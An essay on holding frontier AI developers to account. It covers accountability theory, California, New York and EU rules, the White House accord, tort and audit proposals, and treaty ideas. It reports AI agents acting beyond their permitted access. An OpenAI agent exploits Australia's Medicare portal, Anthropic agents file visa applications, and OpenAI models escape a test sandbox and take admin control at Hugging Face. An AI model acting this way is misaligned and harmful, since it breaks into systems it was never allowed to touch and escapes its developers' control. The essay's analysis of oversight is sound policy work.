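# Holding AI developers to account under weak regulators, unstable US politics and great-power competition

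## What it means to hold an AI developer to account, and which rules bind in December 2026

A few companies, known in AI policy as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their models write software, do research and increasingly act on computer networks without a person approving each step. Much of the law meant to bind these companies is new, and some of the rules treated as law are only promises.

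Three conditions could keep that law from working. The first is regulatory failure, in which a regulator exists but fails to detect, judge or punish the conduct it is meant to control. The second is political instability, in which control of the US government shifts or the people who hold it abuse it. The third is great-power competition, in which governments decide that domestic rules would give China the lead in AI. The damage each could do depends on what accountability consists of, and people often use that word loosely as a term of approval.

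### An actor, a forum and the chance of consequences

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the term "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted a definition narrow enough for a researcher to tell whether a given arrangement qualified. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain its conduct to an identifiable forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

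The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. The definition also fits a frontier developer fairly well, provided that something obliges the company to answer to a forum. Bovens had in mind European officials, who, unlike private companies, exercise delegated public power, but his scheme already includes forums that never delegated anything to the actor, and he gives courts as an example.

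The relationship can be divided into three stages: information, judgement and consequence. The actor reports what it did and why. The forum questions the report and the conduct, then approves or condemns what the actor did. Consequences may follow. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement, keeps this sequence, starting with answerability and ending with consequences.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include the last stage, in which the actor may face consequences, or whether reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes it because an actor who faces no possibility of sanction is merely supplying information, though the sanction need not actually be imposed. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, cannot formally punish anyone. Consequences in his sense include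 fines, criminal penalties, public disgrace and a veto, which lets the forum block or amend the actor's decision. In AI policy, the equivalent of the veto is stop power, the legal authority to block or halt the training, release or use of a model.

Bovens adds that the body that judges need not be the one that punishes. An audit office, for example, exposes waste and leaves parliament to put pressure on the minister. Several governments now have AI safety institutes that test models but cannot fine anyone. On this view, such an institute can still help hold developers to account, as long as somebody else acts on its findings.

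Three neighbouring ideas get mixed up with accountability, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

Transparency is a precondition for accountability, but a developer that publishes extensively about its models is still not accountable unless a particular body has the standing to question what it publishes. Companies also sometimes answer to a regulator in confidence while the public sees nothing.

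Liability, the duty to pay for harm, belongs to the consequence stage, where Bovens lists civil remedies. It usually requires a victim who can prove a loss and a court with jurisdiction, so an incident that injures nobody may never reach court. A settlement can also end a case before the company has explained anything.

Voluntary commitments are harder to classify. Bovens accepts that an obligation can be informal or self-imposed, and he gives voluntary audits as an example, so a pledge can count as accountability even if no statute backs it. But he also says that the actor must feel obliged to come forward and must not be free to give whatever account it likes. A developer that volunteers to explain itself can stop when doing so is against its interests. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 has this weakness because it is voluntary. Binding oversight is stricter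 because it imposes duties that a developer cannot drop at will, that someone else checks, and that carry legal consequences.

Another Bovens article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is an actor's openness and willingness to admit fault. The mechanism is an institutional arrangement that can hold an actor to account, whatever the actor's character. A company can show plenty of the virtue where the mechanism hardly exists, and something close to that happened in Australia in 2026.

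### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was running an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by taking its own steps on a computer, in an internal training and evaluation environment. The agent had the harmless task of researching public spending on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's article *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*.

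*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government tabled in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. Medicare manages data on more than 27 million people (VicNews, *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?*, 2026). Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, still 18 June in the United States, the agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files and wrote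 a small test file to the server. It obtained both public and non-public data.

**Information.** OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing what the company described as billions of past agent runs. OpenAI then waited at least 29 days, until 10 September, to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email came 83 days after the breach by Australian dates, or 84 if the breach is dated by American time.

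The forum was slow as well. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, published by HeadTopics, reports that the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice. OpenAI knew of the breach by then, but it is unclear whether Altman did.

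No Australian rule required OpenAI to send the email. Both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notification was currently at their own discretion, as Renju Jose of Reuters reported in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's message, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. So the information stage did work, but it came late and happened because OpenAI chose to start it.

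Even then, the forum depended on the actor for the facts. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo listed credentials among the things the model had viewed. The Australian government could settle the point because it ran its own review of the incident, but it has released only the recommendations. Albanese suggested that it withheld the rest for national security reasons.

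The judgement stage worked best, with explanation, questioning and a verdict much as Bovens describes them. On 6 October Kwon appeared in Sydney before a parliamentary committee of 12 Labor, Liberal and independent members, and opened with an apology. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone, and because its staff had treated the matter as a technical one to raise with technical counterparts. He conceded that neither reason was good enough. The committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

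The committee's authority was limited, though. Altman declined to appear and his deputy took his place, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The newspaper also observed that the Australian government is keen to attract investment from American AI companies. A forum that wants something from the actor it is judging will probably be more lenient.

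**Consequence.** When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in September, he said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Associated Press, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution, but there has been none. HeadTopics reported that the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This is a strange reason, since the victim was the government, which had by then set up a taskforce and a review.

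HeadTopics also stated that the agent had broken no current law. That may be right, but no published finding supports it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked him on 10 November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically committed an offence. By the start of December, no fine, charge or order against OpenAI was publicly known.

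OpenAI did answer for the Medicare breach by Bovens's definition, which counts bad publicity as a consequence. The company said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day and running about 7,000 dedicated graphics processors to search its records for similar incidents, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. It also changed its behaviour. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, KBC reported in *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

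OpenAI found its own mistake, reported it, apologised in public and reported the next one much faster, but no statute required this and the company could have chosen differently at every step. Kwon himself described it as having tried to find a standard for "our voluntary actions". A developer with less to lose from silence, or one whose lawyer advised silence, would not have told the Australian government. The episode can also be read as a case for leaving things as they are, since the company improved without a statute and a heavy fine might have taught other developers to keep quiet. That argument has some force, and the Australian plans take account of it: companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties.

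The Australian government seems to have drawn the same lesson. It accepted all 18 recommendations of its review and announced an AI safety regulator that will be able to impose significant penalties on companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents rapidly. One recommendation suggests a possible "failure to prevent" offence, for a company whose model does harm after the company neglected reasonable steps to stop it. The official wording, quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), is more tentative than the announcement: the government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. Legislation is due in parliament in 2027 and will cover only future incidents, so OpenAI will pay no penalty under it for the Medicare breach.

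### The rules in force or enacted

Elsewhere, some duties are already law. In the United States, individual states have enacted them, while federal bills on frontier AI are still pending. The European Union has legislated for all its members. The table sets out the three statutes that matter most for frontier developers.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Stop power |
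| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish transparency reports; report critical safety incidents; send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use; protect whistleblowers | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation | None |
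| New York, RAISE Act (effective 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers, with a similar revenue threshold | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours of establishing that one occurred | State Attorney General, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No express power to block a release |
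| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models (Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Document the model; for systemic-risk models, also test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes: the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

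Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond disclosure in one respect, by requiring annual audits from 2028. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 are mostly about the private bodies that check AI systems, and put fewer duties on developers.

SB 53 was the earliest of the American laws, and New York's resembles it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the law's duties, which are mostly documentation and reporting. Developers must publish a framework and transparency reports about each model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services incident reports and rolling summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

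A large developer can incur a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, according to a legislative analysis from the California Legislature. This gives legal force to promises the company wrote for itself and moves them partway from voluntary commitment to binding oversight. But the developer also decides what the framework contains, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise little. It may also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes material changes and its reasons for them.

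SB 53 also makes developers accountable to the state without making all their disclosures public. The bill's text exempts incident reports and risk summaries from the California Public Records Act, so a state office can read about dangerous incidents that journalists, researchers and foreign governments cannot see. Confidentiality helps keep details of security holes from attackers and encourages companies to report more frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the state acted on what it learned.

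Legislators weakened the bill through amendments. According to another analysis from the California Legislature, these cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, moved risk assessments for internally used models out of public disclosure, and narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm.

The narrowing affects how SB 53 applies to the Medicare breach. Under the final text, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agent in Australia injured nobody. A separate category covers models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls, but the reporting on the Medicare agent describes no such deception. So OpenAI, a Californian company, probably did not have to report the incident to California. If it had been required to, the report would have gone to the state's Office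 of Emergency Services, which has no duty to pass it on to the Australian government.

The fine would also have been small for OpenAI, which spends more than the $1 million maximum every two days on its internal search for similar incidents. Penalties apply per violation and could add up, and a finding that a company broke the law does damage beyond the fine, so the maximum somewhat understates the deterrent, but it is still low. The European maximum is much higher, at 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

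The EU is also the only one of the three with stop power in the table's sense. But its power to restrict, withdraw or recall applies to models on the market. The Medicare agent was an unreleased model inside a training and evaluation environment, so there would have been nothing on the market to withdraw. Stop power applies least to training and internal use, where this incident began.

### Where the three conditions act

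With the stages separated, it is possible to say where each of the three conditions would do its damage.

Regulation can fail at the information, judgement or consequence stage. A regulator that lacks regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, skill, access or money for its task, fails first at the information stage, because it receives reports that nobody there can read critically. The email that sat in a public inbox in Canberra is a small example. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked of the government's plan for independent testing, "Where are those people in the plan?" Delegated oversight, in which the state leaves the checking to private auditors or to the company, also affects information, since the forum sees only what the checker passes on. Regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, affects judgement, because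 the forum has all the facts but finds them acceptable. A regulator with good information and sound judgement can still fail at the consequence stage if its penalties are trivial or its lawyers are outnumbered. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who counted "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning" as part of accountability itself. Legislatures tend to leave this work until after the law has passed.

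Political instability mainly affects judgement and consequence. A statute can remain law but go unenforced when the people in charge of it change. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General of California, who is elected, can sue for civil penalties. At the federal level, much depends on for-cause protection, the rule that an official can be removed only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. Without it, a president who dislikes a decision can replace the official who made it.

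Abuse is harder to fit in than neglect, because it can meet every element of Bovens's definition of accountability. If a government uses its powers to punish a developer for the developer's politics, the company must explain itself, the forum questions and judges it, and consequences follow. Bovens would not call this good, because he separates whether accountability exists from whether an arrangement is adequate, which he assesses from democratic, constitutional and learning perspectives. More accountability in the narrow sense does not by itself stop a government from misusing it, and may give the government better tools for doing so.

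Great-power competition mostly acts before any of the stages, by discouraging governments from creating an obligation at all. The race argument is that binding rules at home would hand the lead in AI to a rival power. Without an obligation, the developer has no forum to report to. Where rules do exist, competition most strongly discourages governments from imposing the most severe consequence. A government that believes it is in a race can accept a fine, which lets the developer keep working, but it is less willing to halt a training run, because the delay would help the rival. Secrecy may also spread, so that information about a model's abilities goes to security agencies instead of the regulator or parliament.

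Great-power competition could also strengthen accountability. A state that regards a model as strategically important has its own reasons to demand access, tighten security and find out quickly when an agent escapes control. Rivalry might even create an additional forum, if the powers agreed on limits and each had to show the other that its companies kept to them. The information stage would then take the form of verification, in which the parties check each other's compliance, and governments as well as companies would have to give an account.

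## Four views on how AI developers can be made to answer

Almost everyone in the American debate now says that frontier developers should answer for what their models do, but they disagree about who should hold the developers to account. Some want a federal law and a regulator that can block a model. President Donald Trump's administration would mostly let the companies check themselves. Others trust courts, insurers, states and private auditors more than any central regulator. A fourth group thinks no domestic rule will last unless the United States and China agree on limits.

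People can hold more than one of these views. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has pushed for government guardrails, signed a voluntary accord with Trump and called for a global slowdown. But each view depends on different facts, and evidence that supports one can weaken another.

### A federal law with a stop power

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their public release. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, called the order an important step in the right direction. But he also said that voluntary frameworks were "not enough", the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. He wanted the government to have the power "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk".

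The case for such a power starts from the size of the possible harm. Several developers are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California at Berkeley, says the companies themselves admit there is a good chance that success would end human life. He compared the project to Russian roulette in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). According to the same article, Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. A fine is no use against harm on that scale, since no one may survive to enforce it. If Russell is even roughly right, a regulator can act in time only by imposing consequences before release, or earlier.

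The next claim is that companies cannot supply this check themselves. After the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, over a relationship that could have let powerful chips reach China, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said his actions showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted". Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, gave a reason that applies to honest executives too. She said that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do. A company may therefore sincerely promise to control its models but be unable to do so.

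Presidents acting alone cannot provide the check either, and the best evidence is the Trump administration's record. A White House fact sheet of June 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that he eliminated the Biden administration's AI policies "immediately upon returning to office". The next president could do the same to his. Policy can also change within a single presidency. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the June order, which provided for government scrutiny of models before release, with the approach less than four months later, in September, when the White House "apparently went in the other direction" and endorsed what Trump called self-policing.

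A statute would last longer because Congress would have to vote to repeal it. Supporters conclude that Congress should write the duties into law and give someone the authority to stop a model.

Some of the companies agree with at least the first half of that. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) counts both Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman among those pressing for government guardrails. A law that also binds competitors lets a company be careful without falling behind, which is a respectable reason to want one. A less respectable reason may be that a federal law could displace stricter state laws, which is known as preemption. Members of Congress have not agreed on whether it should.

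These calls do not amount to support for stop power. The Associated Press found it unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. Most of the leading proposals in Congress are milder than what Aguirre asked for. They include safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules. Some lawmakers want a "kill switch", but in the version the Associated Press describes, the company must keep the ability to shut down its own systems after a breach and still decides when to use it. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a new group called Irreplaceable wants a halt to all frontier development so that Congress has time to legislate well.

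A federal law may still go unenforced under a new president, so people who want one for its permanence should care as much about who enforces it, and who can fire that person, as about what it forbids.

### Self-policing

The Trump administration bases its view on competition with China. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, summarised the president's position this way: the United States cannot allow China to take the lead in AI. The June fact sheet lists regulation among the things that could make America lose its lead. It credits Trump with a plan to remove "onerous regulations" and with an order against the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that varying state laws create. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president, JD Vance, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies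 instead of regulating them.

Competition alone would only justify having few rules. The case for self-policing also depends on a claim about knowledge, which National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* puts better than the president has. The companies know things about their systems that regulators and outsiders may not. A rule that prescribes each technical safeguard could be obsolete soon after a regulator writes it, whereas a general commitment to maintain working controls and allow independent testing could outlast several generations of models. Developers also need customers to trust them, which gives them a commercial reason to stop their models from breaking into other people's computers. On this view, the government should let the companies design their own controls, keep itself informed, and avoid laws that would slow them down.

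The administration's main document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. (Trump has ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" where they used to say "artificial intelligence", hence the name.) The signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. It fills one page, and its core is four layers of control:

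1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
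4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor, and sees that the company deals with the problems.

This goes beyond a promise of good conduct and covers training as well as release, unlike Europe's power to withdraw a model. The structure is also familiar. National Law Review points out that banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies routinely rely on independent testing, because managers should not be the only judges of whether their own controls work.

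The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It carries no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. It also leaves open who may act as an auditor, what the auditor must test, and what the board committee must do on learning of a serious problem. The company chooses and pays the auditor and need not publish the report. The Accord copies the form of financial auditing, but an accounting firm that audits a listed American company works under a statute, and a federal oversight board inspects its work.

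In Bovens's terms, the forum at the end of the chain is the company's own board. Directors can question, judge and dismiss managers, so the arrangement may produce accountability inside the company, but it gives nobody outside the standing to ask questions. It also applies only to those who signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

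The text leaves room for binding rules, saying that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. A defender of self-policing can fairly argue that companies and auditors should test the controls before Congress writes them into law. That argument gets weaker the longer the controls stay voluntary. President Biden brokered voluntary safety commitments from a similar set of companies in July and September 2023, and the models are much more powerful now.

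On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said its purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of all Americans. Its members are to consult companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and to report within 120 days, by around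 1 February 2027.

Clayton has since sounded less supportive of self-policing than the president does. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said on 17 October, in a television interview reported by MeriTalk (2026). He said a central priority was a process for companies to report incidents promptly and fully, and that the Force was considering making such reports mandatory. As an example, he cited Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He also rejected the idea that a company can blame its system's autonomy, saying "you are responsible" if a product hacks a website.

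These are strong words from the official in charge, and a compulsory reporting rule would be binding oversight, though narrow. But a police officer enforces laws, and Congress had passed no federal law on frontier AI for Clayton to enforce. The Force can recommend one. His statement about responsibility also doesn't settle who pays for a hack, which is for courts to decide. For now, he mostly wants to be kept informed. In the same interview, he said that the government should be informed at each step without "holding people back".

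The administration did get the companies to agree to deadlines. Its officials met the six signatories on 3 December, and the White House issued a statement, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes at length. By 31 December 2026, each company is to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", and the companies are to announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls" (Sputnik, *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026). By 31 January 2027, they are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and each "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

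Deadlines make a voluntary promise easier to check, since in February anyone can ask whether a company has hired its auditor. But the December commitment on technical controls is just to publish a plan for them, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. Each company is also to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditor may have little to audit against at first. The companies will write those standards largely among themselves. According to the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), they agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

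### Courts, insurers, states and private auditors

Some people would rather spread oversight of AI developers among many forums, so that no company or president can control them all. They think a powerful AI regulator, if Congress created one, would be a single point of failure. It would need staff who understand frontier models, and most such people work for the companies or hope to. It would learn about new models largely from the developers, and it would write rules more slowly than they release products. Its head might depend on the goodwill of a president, who could use the regulator's power to block models against a company that had annoyed him.

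Courts are the oldest of these forums. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for using them in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Tort law lets people sue for harm done to them. Weil starts from the same premise as the case for self-policing, that developers understand their systems best. He concludes that developers should decide which precautions to take and should pay when they decide badly. Under this approach, officials don't have to know the right precautions in advance.

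One objection to relying on liability is that a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, or leave no court in which to sue. A company that would go bankrupt either way has no financial reason to care whether it causes a large disaster or an enormous one. Weil would therefore let courts act earlier. When a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a far worse one, they could add punitive damages to reflect the disaster that did not happen. He would also require developers to carry insurance, which gives insurers their own reason to monitor them closely.

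In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House that year, proposes that government license private organisations to set standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, but developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The government would supervise the certifiers and could withdraw the licence of any that ignored bad conduct by the companies it certified. Competing certifiers could revise their standards faster than an agency could, and the government would need to understand a few certifiers instead of every model.

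Ball and Weil both distrust a central regulator, but they want nearly opposite things from the courts. Weil relies on lawsuits to make developers careful, while Ball would protect developers from some lawsuits as a reward for certification. Ball's approach may improve safety more than unpredictable lawsuits would if the certifiers are good, but if they are lax, the public loses those lawsuits and gets little in return.

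California has begun to build something in between. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes as the first American rules on who may audit AI. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state. Auditors may not take work if a financial or business interest is likely to cloud their judgement, may not evaluate their own earlier work, and must keep their reports for at least ten years. A voluntary upper tier of auditors, called Independent Verification Organizations, will hold a state credential. Developers do not have to hire any of these auditors, but an audit can help a company reduce its liability, which is a weak form of Ball's exchange.

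An auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the White House Accord needs rules of this kind, because a credible market "protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a company that chooses its own auditor can indeed pass over a strict one for a lenient one. Private oversight therefore seems to need a public body to set the terms, which brings back some of the dependence on government that its supporters wanted to avoid.

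State governments may also move beyond a supporting role. Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered his officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing the state's accredited verifiers inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government would verify. A state with such a switch would come close to having the stop power that others want Washington to have.

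The best practical argument for having many forums is that several are already at work. Crowell & Moring lists private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, congressional committees, federal agencies and foreign governments among those investigating the industry increasingly aggressively. A company that satisfies one may still have to answer to the others. But nobody coordinates them, and they can work against each other. Some plaintiffs have brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of colluding to "pace" development. A court could punish developers for agreeing to go slower, which is what another group of reformers wants them to do.

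### Agreement between the great powers

That group takes the race argument seriously. Even a government that passes strict rules will come under pressure to relax them when the other side announces a better model. An AI system that escapes human control would also endanger people outside the country that built it, so binding only one country's companies removes only part of the risk. The group therefore concludes that durable rules have to cover both the United States and China, and that each must be able to see that the other is complying.

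Amodei has made a parallel argument about companies. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, sets out three steps, according to the news agency ANI. Developers should admit outside evaluators to work within their companies, the industry should coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments should cooperate globally. Each step is harder than the one before because it needs the consent of more people. Anthropic could commit to outside evaluators by itself, and it did. Coordinating on pace takes several companies, and the antitrust suits show that those that try it may be sued.

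Altman said he agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Musk also endorsed the essay. The same slogan became the title of an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Heads of competing companies rarely ask for a slowdown in their own business, so these statements are some evidence that they are worried. They are weaker evidence that they would accept a slowdown. One that binds everyone also protects whoever is ahead when it begins, and company heads risk little by favouring a global agreement that nobody expects soon. Within three weeks of the essay, Amodei and Musk had both signed the Accord, none of whose four layers mentions going slower.

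The most complete plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. In November 2025 its researchers published the full text of an example treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model and bans research towards superintelligence, until developers can build it safely. Because the parties would not trust each other, they would track the specialised chips that training requires and check what the owners use them for.

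The drafters acknowledge that under the treaty the world would forgo some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would take losses. They also concede that the treaty opens some paths to authoritarian power, though they think fewer than the present course does. They still recommend it because they consider a race to superintelligence worse than all of this. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at a fraction of a percent would see the same drawbacks as a good argument against the treaty.

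A treaty would make governments answer to each other, but they would still need domestic law. The United States could hardly promise that OpenAI would stay below a limit without the legal power to enforce it. Supporters of a treaty therefore also need the government to have the power to stop a developer. Their main disagreement with people who would start with a federal law is over whether one country can go first.

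Trump shares their premise that rules at home would help China, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that the US should have few rules and beat China.

### The questions of fact on which they part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much growth or freedom a person would give up for safety. But much of it is about facts, and evidence can bear on those.

1. How serious are the risks, and how well have researchers shown them? The case for a stop power, and still more the case for a treaty, depends on harms that nobody could repair afterwards. If the worst that models do resembles the Medicare breach, then incident reports, lawsuits and embarrassment may be enough.

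2. Can a regulator keep up with developers and stay independent of them? Supporters of a federal law need it to manage both reasonably well. The defenders of self-policing and of private auditors both doubt it. Their doubt cuts two ways, because officials who cannot understand a model may also be unable to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

3. Does presidential control make oversight unreliable, or turn it into a weapon? A stop power in the hands of an official whom the president can dismiss may go unused for friends of the White House and fall on its enemies. If that danger is large and the law cannot contain it, the argument for dispersing power among courts and states gets much stronger.

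4. Does competition with China leave room for binding rules? Trump's case for self-policing and the reformers' case for a treaty both assume that one country pays heavily for acting alone. If rules cost little speed, or if the American lead is large enough to spend some of it on safety, both lose their main premise, and Congress could legislate without waiting for Beijing.

5. Could rival powers agree on limits and check them? A treaty that one side can secretly break might be worse than none, since the honest party would slow down alone. Here supporters of a treaty have to show that inspectors could detect a forbidden training run, and that both governments would want to let them try.

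6. Do accidents and elections lead to binding law? Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, after a summer and autumn of AI incidents. Trump can still veto their bills. A federal stop power that cannot pass protects nobody, however good the case for it, and the Accord's talk of codifying its steps "over time" also depends on whether Congress ever acts.

7. What holds developers to account when the federal government does not? Lawsuits, insurance, state laws, foreign regulators and audits would then have to do the work, and it matters whether they can change what a developer does before a disaster or only divide up the bill after one.

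## How serious are the risks, and how well are they shown?

The evidence for outside oversight of frontier AI developers ranges from break-ins by AI agents, which the victims have confirmed, to predictions about systems that nobody has built. Advocates of oversight have been able to cite real cases of agents entering computers without permission only since July 2026. The known damage is modest, and nobody appears to have been hurt.

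### What the agents did

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment that was supposed to give them no direct internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that other developers use. Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised by Philipp Dubach, dates the first recovered action to 9 July and the entry into its main systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut the models off on 13 July, after more than 17,000 recorded actions.

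The agents gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have changed its private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, published by DeepLearning.AI. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets. Altering those would have been much worse, because the changes could have spread to everyone who downloaded them.

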